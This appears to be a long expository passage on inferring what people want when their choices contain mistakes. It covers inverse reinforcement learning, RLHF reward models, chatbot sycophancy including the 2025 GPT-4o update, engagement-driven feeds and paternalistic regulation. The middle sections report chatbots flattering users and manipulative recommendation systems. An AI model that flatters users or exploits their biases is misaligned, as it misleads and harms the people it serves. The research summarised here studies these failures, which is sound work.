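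However, the observer must know the true probabilities, and the doctor's mistakes must be of this kind. Suppose her c is really 0.4, but she thinks every patient's risk is twice what it is. She will treat patients whose true risk is 20% or more, and the observer will infer that c is 0.2. He will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it only one and a half times as bad. As with Dana's bicycle insurance, the observer can't tell an exaggerated risk from a stronger dislike of the outcome.

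### Limits on mistakes instead of models of them

Some researchers no longer try to describe how people go wrong and assume only a limit on how much they lose by it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several people who share a reward function but all act imperfectly. Their algorithm takes a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. It then finds the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

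Suppose Felix's rewards for cooking and a takeaway are rescaled to add up to 1, and cooking is really worth 0.8 and a takeaway 0.2. He orders a takeaway on 80% of evenings, so he loses an average of 0.48 an evening compared with always cooking. If the algorithm knows that he loses at most 0.48, it can rule out only values of cooking above 0.8. It is still very unsure which he prefers, but it is no longer confident of the wrong answer.

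The algorithm can learn more from his sister Greta, who has the same tastes, cooks on 90% of evenings and so loses 0.06 on average. If it knows that she loses at most 0.06, it can also rule out values of cooking below about 0.47. The feasible set shrinks to 0.47 to 0.8, so cooking is probably better and at worst only slightly worse.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the feasible set, and that the set contains the true reward function if all the limits are correct. They measure the remaining error by the most that truly optimal behaviour could lose under any reward function still in the set. This error is small if some mixture of the people's behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are tight. It can also be small when nobody is close to optimal, if the people differ enough that every badly wrong reward function is ruled out by someone's behaviour. In some cases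 where the first guarantee makes the error arbitrarily small, methods that use a Boltzmann-style model or rank the people still have an error that does not shrink.

The limits are hard to set correctly because an observer must already know roughly how badly Felix is choosing, and his behaviour alone does not show this. If the algorithm assumes that he loses at most 0.06, for example, it will infer that cooking is worth no more than about 0.54, which is below the true value.

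*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for learning rewards that remain useful when circumstances change. A robotics laboratory, for example, might want a robot to handle objects that are heavier or more slippery than those in its demonstrations. The algorithm chooses the conditions under which to watch an expert, as Amin and Singh's observer did. It first tries each available set of conditions in turn, then picks the one that should provide the most information about the least certain parts of the reward function. In their experiments, it learned equally useful rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

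They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. Under these assumptions, the loss from using the learned rewards under any of the available conditions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. If the expert is slightly mistaken, there is an additional loss proportional to how far she falls short of the best she could do, which more demonstrations would not remove. This additional loss may be acceptable with a skilled robot operator, but it would be large with someone like Felix.

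### People who are still learning

All these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but many people are still finding out what they like. If a man tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers, his early choices reveal little about his tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what a machine can infer about such a person's tastes without seeing how much he enjoyed each film.

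If the chooser's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the machine can find his favourite option by guessing each time that his latest choice is the best. In the simplest case, the machine's total loss is at most one unit more than the limit on his total loss. The machine may never learn how he ranks his other options, because he can stop trying them long before he has shown which he likes least.

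The machine can learn the rewards themselves if the chooser follows the Boltzmann rule using his current estimates of how good each option is, and if those estimates approach the truth quickly enough. It counts how often he picks each option and uses the rule to work back from those frequencies to the rewards, which requires knowing his α and the sum of all the options' rewards. Neither result covers Felix, who loses as much each evening after years of takeaways as he did at the start.

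While a person is still learning, her choices depend on her beliefs about her options, and those beliefs may be wrong. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover these beliefs rather than the true rewards. Their example is watching a friend try out slot machines in a casino without seeing what she wins. They assume that she picks each machine with a probability that depends, in a roughly known way, on how much she expects each one to pay and how unsure she is. The observer must also know how unsure she was at the start and be able to estimate the probability of each choice.

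Under these assumptions, Petriconi and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the inferred beliefs while the friend is still trying several machines, but the inference becomes unstable once she settles on one. The Boltzmann rule shows why, although Petriconi and colleagues use a different formula. With an α of 1, someone who picks one of two machines 99% of the time must think it better by 4.6, and someone who picks it 99.9% of the time must think it better by 6.9. An observer would typically need a few hundred choices to tell these two people apart. Going from 50% to 50.9%, which is also a change of 0.9 percentage points, changes the inferred difference between the machines by only 0.04.

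Once a friend's behaviour is steady enough to predict easily, it reveals little about how much worse she thinks the other machines are, and it does not show whether she is right. A friend who gave up on a good machine after an unlucky start may behave the same way for a long time as one who correctly found that it pays badly.

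## Learning from approval, clicks and conversations

Companies that run chatbots and video feeds mostly record which answers people approve of, how long they stay and what they choose next, and use these records to decide what to show them. They seldom test what their users know. If the records reflect users' mistakes as well as their preferences, the companies may cater to those mistakes too.

### How ratings become a training target

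In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the standard method, in which the developer assumes that raters follow the Boltzmann rule and chooses the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. The chatbot then writes its own answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score highly.

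Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should quit her job to open a café. A frank answer that points out the flaws in her plan is worth 2 to her, and a flattering answer is worth 1. But praise makes an answer seem 1.5 better than it is, so raters in her position judge the flattering answer to be worth 2.5. With an α of 1, they choose it about 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.5 higher than the frank one.

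The reward model has learned people's tastes and errors together, so it predicts their choices correctly but ranks the options wrongly, as the algorithm that watched Felix did.

Training can also exaggerate the bias. Raters choose the flattering answer only 62% of the time, but a chatbot that simply maximised the score would give it every time.

Random errors do less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, then with enough data the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters. Praise breaks this condition because it raises the ratings of only some answers.

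### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

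OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as improvements to the model's use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such doubts, even when the measurements look good.

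The ratings therefore favoured a model that its makers judged worse. But several things changed at once, so the episode does not show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal. Some users may also have got what they wanted. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit all of them.

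*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that might weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, whatever the subject. However, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, so it is not clear that they were rewarding the harmful part.

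### Whether people want flattery or mistake it for advice

Randomised experiments can show more than ratings from ordinary use can. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

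People who talked to the approving version rated its answers 9% higher and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. On a seven-point scale, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Another 804 people, who read about somebody else's conflict and imagined themselves in it, showed the same pattern.

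This is good evidence that people can give higher ratings to advice that is worse for them, but it does not show that flattery is worse than no advice. The disapproving chatbot may have caused much of the difference by making people feel guilty. In the conversations about real conflicts, some people may also have been right not to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The main study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 chatbot conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship, while a control group had none.

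People who used the flattering chatbot felt more understood by their chatbot and found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives outside the study (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and did not feel significantly less understood by those people. The researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support was likely to be harmful, so the difference might be smaller in everyday use.

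The same researchers provide some of the best evidence that people simply like warmth. They had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel is not making a mistake by picking the chatbot that offers it.

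By contrast, participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the flattering and disapproving chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. A person who wants an impartial opinion and mistakes flattery for one doesn't get what she wanted. Her thumbs-up looks the same as one from a person who wanted comfort, just as Colin's signature looks the same as Marta's.

One possible reason for the difference is that each person in those experiments used only one chatbot, whereas the 500 people in Ibrahim's study could compare three. Flattery may be easier to recognise when there is another chatbot to compare it with. If so, thumbs-up ratings are especially likely to contain this mistake, because users usually give them after seeing only one answer.

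People can also tell warmth from flattery to some extent. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged answers at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. In most conditions, answers seemed less warm once they became sycophantic. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where the most extreme flattery seemed warmer again. A chatbot could therefore often be warm without agreeing with everything, but a single rating of the whole answer does not show whether the user liked the warmth or the agreement.

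*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives reasons to be less worried. In the study, 1,500 people were given decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people who decided alone. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction, and users found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. So more flattery does not always win more approval, although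 the ordinary chatbot in this comparison already flattered users.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn from the chatbot's arguments while allowing for its usual level of flattery. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Where the right choice depends on taste, it is less obvious that people benefit from moving closer together. A cautious investor and a bold one may both be right about what suits them, and advice that draws them towards the middle could make both worse off.

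### Raters with different aims

A reward model usually learns from many people's ratings without knowing who gave which rating or why. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, aims or biases. They prove that when hidden context is present, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory equal to an answer's average chance of winning a comparison with another answer.

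Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and reading about the grant has a utility of −1 for each of them and 10 for each of the other students. The average utility is then 1.2 per student. But 80% of the ratings go against including the information, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out.

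More ratings would not help, because comparisons show which answer each person prefers but not by how much. If the information were worth only 2 to each poorer student, leaving it out would be better on average, yet the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone.

The ranking of two answers can even depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, though it would have scored A higher without C in the data. The majority could make A score highest by falsely ranking B last, so raters who understand the system have a reason to lie.

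To see what happens with real ratings, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each set of ratings and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Ratings used for training | Harmful answer scores higher than the safe one | Agrees with raters about which answer is more helpful |
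|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the third row often rated a harmful answer above a refusal because harmful answers tend to be more helpful. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores, then judged the answer by the low end of that range. An answer that one group of raters would like and the other would hate has a wide range, so it gets a low score. This roughly halved the failures with little loss of helpfulness.

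A wide range shows that the ratings conflict but not why. The scores could be the same whether half the raters enjoy praise and the other half dislike it, or all of them want frank advice and half mistake praise for it.

### When more use means less self-control

Many platforms rely on clicks and viewing time instead of ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

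In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants to see more. Once she has had enough, she would like to leave, but with probability p the latest item tempts her into looking at another, and this repeats until one fails to tempt her. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. Each item is worth v on average while she still wants to be there and nothing afterwards. She also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead, for every item she looks at. If she visits at all, then on average

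session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She foresees the temptation, so she stays away if the net value is negative. Suppose v is 4 and W is 1, and compare two feeds.

| | q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | Average session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Second feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

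Swapping q and p leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. Even after a million sessions on each feed, the platform could not tell the two apart from session lengths, although the first feed is worth seven times as much to her.

If the owner of the second feed makes it more moreish, its net value to the user falls, even though the longer sessions look like success. When p reaches about 0.86, the average session is eight items long and the net value is zero. If p rises any further, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

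Longer sessions are not always a bad sign. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, a platform that maximises viewing time also comes close to maximising value. When the two goals conflict, the content that people watch longest is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer but gives them less per item. A long series of instructional videos is an example of the second kind if one short video would have done.

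Surveys could help a platform find out which kind of content it has. In the first feed, users who stay longer should be more satisfied on average. In the second, satisfaction should eventually fall as sessions get longer. This relies on users answering honestly, and on the model's normative assumption that a user's real preference is her considered wish to leave rather than the temptation to stay.

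What people watch can differ greatly from what they value when an algorithm picks from a wide choice of content. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a system that chose one video a day for each user from 1,000 options. Some features of a video matched users' tastes, while others, such as cliffhangers, were only tricks to keep them watching. When the system had information on both users' tastes and their weaknesses, and chose videos to get them to finish, they finished about 77% of the time. When it picked the video they would enjoy most, they finished only 46% of the time.

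On a scale where doing something else is worth zero, the first system left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. The exact numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed people enjoy other activities. But even a system that started with information only about people's tastes left them worse off, because it was optimized to get videos watched and learned their weaknesses from the results.

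### A biased user who looks unbiased

An assistant that works with the same person for months can watch her try things and settle on favourites. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether the assistant could tell from her choices that she misjudges her own experiences.

Suppose Rosa tries one of four sleep remedies each night, and an app sees which one she takes but not how she sleeps. When a remedy helps, she notices with probability u, which is 0.75. When it does not help, she thinks it did with probability v, which is 0.15. If a remedy really helps on a share μ of nights, the share on which she thinks it helped is

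ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

For a remedy that helps 60% of the time, this is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 51%. Another user, Sam, judges his sleep accurately, but the remedies work for him exactly as often as Rosa thinks they work for her.

| Remedy | Helps Rosa | Rosa thinks it helped | Helps Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| B | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 51% | 51% |
| D | 35% | 36% | 36% |

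Biechy and colleagues assume that both users start with the same beliefs and choose by Thompson sampling, a standard rule for trying out options. Each night, the user draws a random guess about each remedy from her current beliefs and takes the remedy with the highest guess, so she sometimes tries remedies she is unsure about.

On the first night, Rosa and Sam have the same chance of choosing each remedy. Whichever they take, they also have the same chance of thinking it worked. Their beliefs the next morning therefore follow the same distribution, as do their choices the following night and every night after that. The app can learn nothing about which kind of user it has, however many nights it observes.

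In simulations, three methods of classifying users by their choices were each correct about 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the two types apart. An app might avoid this problem if it already knew how well the remedies work, perhaps from data on many other users, but the theorem allows for any success rates.

Here the ambiguity does little harm, because remedy C is best for both users. It matters more if the bias changes the order of the remedies. With a u of 0.3 and a v of 0.8, Rosa would think that remedy A worked on 70% of nights and remedy C on only 50%, and she would tend to settle on A, which is the worst for her. A helpful app would steer her away from A, but not an accurate user for whom A really works on 70% of nights.

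### The confirmation trap

Confirmation bias makes people interpret new evidence as support for their existing opinions, so the errors it causes, unlike Rosa's, depend on what a person already believes. In the version that Biechy and colleagues study, a person always recognises a success, but the more she trusts an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes.

She can then get stuck, because a few apparent successes make her more confident, which hides more of the failures and makes her more confident still. The researchers prove that if she starts out believing the alternatives are very unlikely to be almost perfect, there is a nonzero chance that she will choose an inferior option forever and think it works every time. An unbiased person who uses the same rule eventually finds the best option, so her losses grow more and more slowly, while the average loss of people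 with the bias keeps growing in proportion to time.

One simulation had four options that worked 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Users began by expecting the first to work two-thirds of the time and the others a quarter of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, a biased user got stuck on the first option. After 1,000 choices, biased users had lost, on average, 17 times as much as unbiased ones. The simulated bias was very strong, though. Even at the start, biased users saw eight out of nine of the first option's failures as successes.

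The proof that Rosa and Sam look alike does not cover this kind of bias. Nobody has yet shown whether choices alone can reveal it.

### Withholding success to expose a bias

Biechy and colleagues propose a more active test, in which the observer makes an option fail every time and watches whether the user stops choosing it. An unbiased user will stop believing that the option works, but a user with strong confirmation bias will keep believing it and keep choosing the option.

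In their example, the user expects the option to work five times out of six, about as confidently as if she had seen five successes and one failure. After m failures, an unbiased user expects it to work 5/(6 + m) of the time. Eight failures lower this to 36%, just below the best alternative at 37.5%. A biased user who sees all eight as successes expects it to work 93% of the time.

The observer can force the user to stay with the option for a fixed number of rounds and then see what she picks. In simulations, this identified 95% of users correctly after about 16 rounds. The observer can also let her choose freely and make the option fail whenever she picks it. This took about 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy, but an unbiased user experienced only about 10 failures instead of 16, because she soon stopped picking the option.

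Those figures are for users who initially notice only about one failure in 3,600. The test is harder when the bias is milder. For users who initially notice one failure in nine, the forced version needed about 24 rounds, and the free version did not reach the target within 600 rounds.

The test cannot detect some biases. Suppose Rosa overlooked a quarter of her good nights but never mistook a bad night for a good one, so that v was 0. She and an accurate user like Sam would both recognize every forced failure, and they would go on behaving identically. With a v of 0.15, she would mistake some forced failures for successes, so the test could in principle distinguish her from Sam, but the researchers do not work out how long that would take. The test also cannot detect Felix's present bias, since he may know exactly how much he enjoys each kind of dinner.

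A user can also persist for good reasons. Someone who has seen 50 successes and 10 failures expects success five times out of six, like the user in the example, but has much more evidence for it. She would need to see 74 failures in a row before the alternative looked better on average. An observer unaware of her experience would mistake her for a biased user.

The researchers also tried a small language model as the observer. Without interventions, it did no better than chance. When it could see which successes the test withheld, its confidence scores ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92% of the time, but its yes-or-no answers were right at most 68% of the time. The researchers have not tried the test on people.

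To test Rosa, the app would have to replace her remedy with a sham for a couple of weeks, and she would lose sleep whether or not she was biased. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use and could drive people away. They would forbid systems to fabricate outcomes, and would allow such tests only when little is at stake and the user has agreed. But a user who knows that the app may be faking failures has a good reason to ignore them, just as a biased user would.

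## How to act when the bias cannot be identified

A tax office can't test every taxpayer for bias, but it still has to decide how to treat people who leave a form until the last day. Ana, who is present-biased, and Ben, who is time-consistent, file at the same rates. By the earlier calculation, forcing everyone who reaches Sunday to file raises Ana's long-run payoff by 1.25 and lowers Ben's by 1. The office could err by overriding people who were choosing well or by leaving others to their mistakes.

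### Averages and regrets

Suppose a share b of the people who reach Sunday are like Ana and the rest are like Ben. Forcing them to file changes the average payoff by 1.25b − (1 − b), or 2.25b − 1. This is positive if b is more than 4/9, or about 44%. More generally, if a measure gains each biased person G and costs everyone else L each, it raises average welfare when

b > L/(G + L).

If the office announced the rule before Saturday, people would adjust their plans. Ana would then gain 0.72 and Ben would lose 0.66, measured from before Saturday, so b would have to be more than 48%.

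The filing records provide no evidence about b, so they support 50% no better than 40%. An official who treats complete ignorance as even odds would set b to 50% and slightly favor forcing people, which would then have an average gain of 0.125. Setting b to 40% would reverse the decision.

The office can also choose a policy without knowing b, by comparing the largest regret each policy could produce. Regret here is what people lose because the office did not know what they were like. If it forces everyone to file and they are all like Ben, the regret is 1 per person. If it leaves everyone alone and they are all like Ana, the regret is 1.25 per person. An office that wants to limit its largest possible regret would therefore force people to file.

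It could do better still by forcing a randomly chosen five-ninths of them. The average regret would then be 5/9 whether they were all like Ana or all like Ben. Few tax offices would want to treat identical taxpayers differently at random, but such a trial would also help estimate b. With the rule announced in advance, 25% of people like Ana and 50% of people like Ben file on Saturday. If 40% of participants filed then, b would be 0.4, assuming everyone was like either Ana or Ben.

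Minimising the largest regret still requires an assumption about people, because it depends on how bad the worst case is. On half of all days, filing costs Ben 12. If it cost him 14 on those days, he would file at the same rates, because he never files on those days. But forcing him to file would leave him worse off by 2 instead of 1. The largest regret from forcing people would then be 2, so the office should leave them alone. The office can't tell from its records whether the figure is 12 or 14.

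### Presuming that people chose well

Schwartz proposes presuming rationality when the facts are missing or ambiguous. In the abstract that Public Citizen reproduces, he argues that this presumption preserves autonomy, that regulators can administer it, and that it is coherent. Under it, the tax office would treat everyone like Ben and reject the Sunday rule, whatever the true value of b.

Autonomy is the easiest ground to understand. Ben has reasons for waiting, and the office lets him act on them without having to explain himself. Wright and Ginsburg (2012), in *Behavioral Law and Economics*, also worry about what regulation based on people's biases implies for liberty. The presumption is easy to administer because officials using it do not have to estimate anybody's β. Coherence is harder to interpret. One reading is that "presume bias" is not a single instruction, because people can be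 biased in opposite directions. Tom ignores the late fee on his credit card and Omar overestimates his chance of paying it, so a regulator who presumed that customers were biased would still have to specify the direction.

The presumption is still a normative assumption, much like the "greedy" explanation of Iris's behaviour, according to which everything she does is best for her. Schwartz acknowledges this. He writes that regulators need "new default normative premises when evidence is lacking", and he does not want them to go back to assuming that everyone is rational. Evidence can override his default, which answers much of the objection.

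But a default matters most when evidence is hard to get. If 80% of the people who reach Sunday are like Ana, people lose an average of 0.8 each for every week the office waits for proof. Lenders would also benefit from the presumption if they could keep the evidence ambiguous, for example by offering only contracts that people like Marta would sign too. Respect for autonomy does not clearly count against the rule in Ana's case, because she would say she wanted it if someone asked her on Friday.

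A legal article, *The Limits of Behavioral Economics in Tort Law*, defends a similar presumption for accident law, except when the people who cause accidents are systematically biased, the law can state the required care as a quantity, and victims can do little to protect themselves. In that case, courts can use punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, to make biased people take enough care.

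Suppose a haulage firm can spend $60 on a brake check that prevents a 1% chance of a $10,000 accident. The check is worth $100, so the law requires it. A firm that believes the chance is only 0.5% expects to pay damages of $50 and skips the check. If courts double the damages, it expects to pay $100 and does the check. Courts can do this without knowing which firms are biased. A firm that knows the true risk would do the check anyway, and the higher damages don't make it too cautious because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing.

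### Measures that cost other people little

In 2003, Colin Camerer and colleagues used the term "asymmetric paternalism" for policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little harm to others. When L in the formula above is small, a measure can be worthwhile even if few people are biased. For example, if each biased person gains 10 and everyone else loses 0.5, the measure is worthwhile when b, the share of people who are biased, is more than about 5%.

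The Sunday rule becomes a measure of this kind if people can leave it. Suppose the office enrols everybody but lets anyone opt out on Friday by ticking a box. Cara, who is present-biased but doesn't know it, expects to file on Sunday with or without the rule, so she has no reason to tick the box.

| Person | What they do on Friday | Effect of the rule on them if they stay in |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Stays in, because she wants the rule | +0.72 |
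| Ben | Opts out | −0.66 |
| Cara | Stays in, because she expects no difference | +1.03 |

The option to leave has to end on Friday. If it were still open on Sunday, Ana would use it whenever filing cost her more than 5.

This scheme relies on Ben noticing the box, and many people stick with a default without thinking about it. It can also fail people who don't foresee their bias. Half of Cara's days have a cost of 7. Suppose a tenth of those days had a cost of 12 instead. She would think the rule could only make her file on the days that cost 12, so she would opt out. But the rule would also make her file on the days that cost 7, when she would otherwise give in. On reaching Sunday, she would be better off with the rule by an average of 1.25.

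Disclosure is the most familiar low-cost measure. The US government issued guidance on disclosure and simplification as regulatory tools in 2010, when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran its office for reviewing regulations. Schwartz thinks disclosure can reduce some reasoning errors as well as ignorance, and that abandoning it for direct control of contract terms would sometimes be premature.

Disclosure can still cost other people a lot, because prices change. If a warning persuaded customers like Tom to give up their credit card, the bank would lose their late fees and might charge Nina more, as it would if the regulator banned the fee. Grubb and Osborne predicted a similar loss from warning phone customers about their allowances. It may be fair for Nina to lose a discount that Tom's mistake pays for, but her loss is still a cost of the warning.

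### Safety rules for loans

In *Making Credit Safer*, Bar-Gill and Warren (2008) argue that governments should regulate loans as they regulate toasters. Suppose better wiring adds $2 to the cost of a toaster and removes a one in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 fire. The wiring is worth $5 to every buyer, but if buyers can't see it, a manufacturer who adds it has to charge more and gets no extra sales. Competition then keeps the dangerous toaster on the market. Bar-Gill and Warren think that consumers are just as badly placed to protect themselves from many common credit products, and that lenders have learned to exploit this.

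Bar-Gill and Warren proposed a single federal regulator that would evaluate the safety of credit products and police features designed to trick borrowers. Congress created a body of this kind, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in 2010. Bar-Gill and Warren deny that regulation would stifle the market. They argue that safety rules let people choose toasters for their convenience, durability and style, because buyers can assume the toaster won't explode.

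Schwartz's examples show a weakness in the comparison. No informed buyer wants faulty wiring, but Marta wants the variable-rate mortgage, and Ruth would rather pay late fees than go to a pawnshop. Banning such terms risks overriding good choices. Bar-Gill and Warren would accept part of this objection. They want intervention only where markets have demonstrably failed, and they say disclosure or a safety rating might sometimes be enough to make sellers offer safe products. Like Schwartz, they ask for evidence first, but they think the evidence on credit cards, mortgages and payday loans already shows that these markets have failed.

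Regulators can also justify restricting loans without knowing who is biased, because repossessions harm neighbours and can destabilise the economy. If a loan is worth 20 to a borrower but costs other people 25 on average, a regulator has a reason to restrict it however carefully the borrower chose. Schwartz notes that Congress assumed there was no such harm to outsiders when it decided to regulate how lenders describe their loans rather than the loans' terms. That assumption is hard to make about mortgages after the subprime crisis, though it remains more plausible for gym memberships.

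### Whether there is a preference to recover

All these calculations treat Ana's long-run payoff as the measure of what is good for her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether economists are entitled to use such a measure. They say that behavioural economists commonly treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. They call this "preference purification", following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who endorses the approach. Richard Thaler and Sunstein, for example, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

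Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but the shell gets tired, hungry and distracted. Economists assume that the inner agent is rational without giving a psychological account of it. If there is no such agent, correcting someone's errors may not yield any particular preference.

One of their examples is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it. Either way, a student went home with a mug or with money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. So large a difference is hard to justify, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

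Their second example comes from Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, in which workers chose snacks to eat a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The afternoon group chose more unhealthy snacks for the same delivery time. A person's hunger today should not affect what she eats a week later, but neither group's choice is obviously correct.

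Even the formal theory of rational choice doesn't settle such questions. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the Allais paradox, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first case and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

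Let u be the value of $500,000 to such a person, w the value of $2,500,000, and 0 the value of winning nothing. Under expected utility theory, a rational person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Taking the certain sum then implies that u > 0.89u + 0.1w, or 0.11u > 0.1w, while taking the larger prize in the second case implies that 0.11u < 0.1w. These inequalities cannot both be true, but the theory permits either one, so it does not determine which choice she should change.

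On Sunday morning, before she knows how hard filing will be, Ana values the refund at 5. By that measure, she expects to gain 1.25 if the tax office leaves her alone and nothing if it forces her to file. So the rule makes her 1.25 better off by her long-run view and 1.25 worse off by her Sunday view. The office can calculate a threshold of 4/9 only after it has decided that the long-run view is the one that counts.

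Leaving people alone may not be neutral either. Thaler and Sunstein describe a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, and she can't give customers what they would have chosen on their own, because what they choose depends on where she puts it. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the food in the way she thinks is best for the customers. But they also say that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement, and it is not clear what judgement the director could consult if the customers' preferences change with the layout. She could ask them whether they are happy with their lunches, but Infante and colleagues point out that people's reports of their happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

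The best reply to the critique is that many mistakes can be identified without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues concede this for household energy, where rival suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs and people often fail to find the cheapest. Everyone can agree that paying less for the same thing is better. Colin's case is similar, since he wants to keep his home both when he signs the mortgage and afterwards, and evidence can contradict his forecast of house prices. The critique is much stronger when applied to present bias and the two prices of the mug, where the person may have all the facts right.

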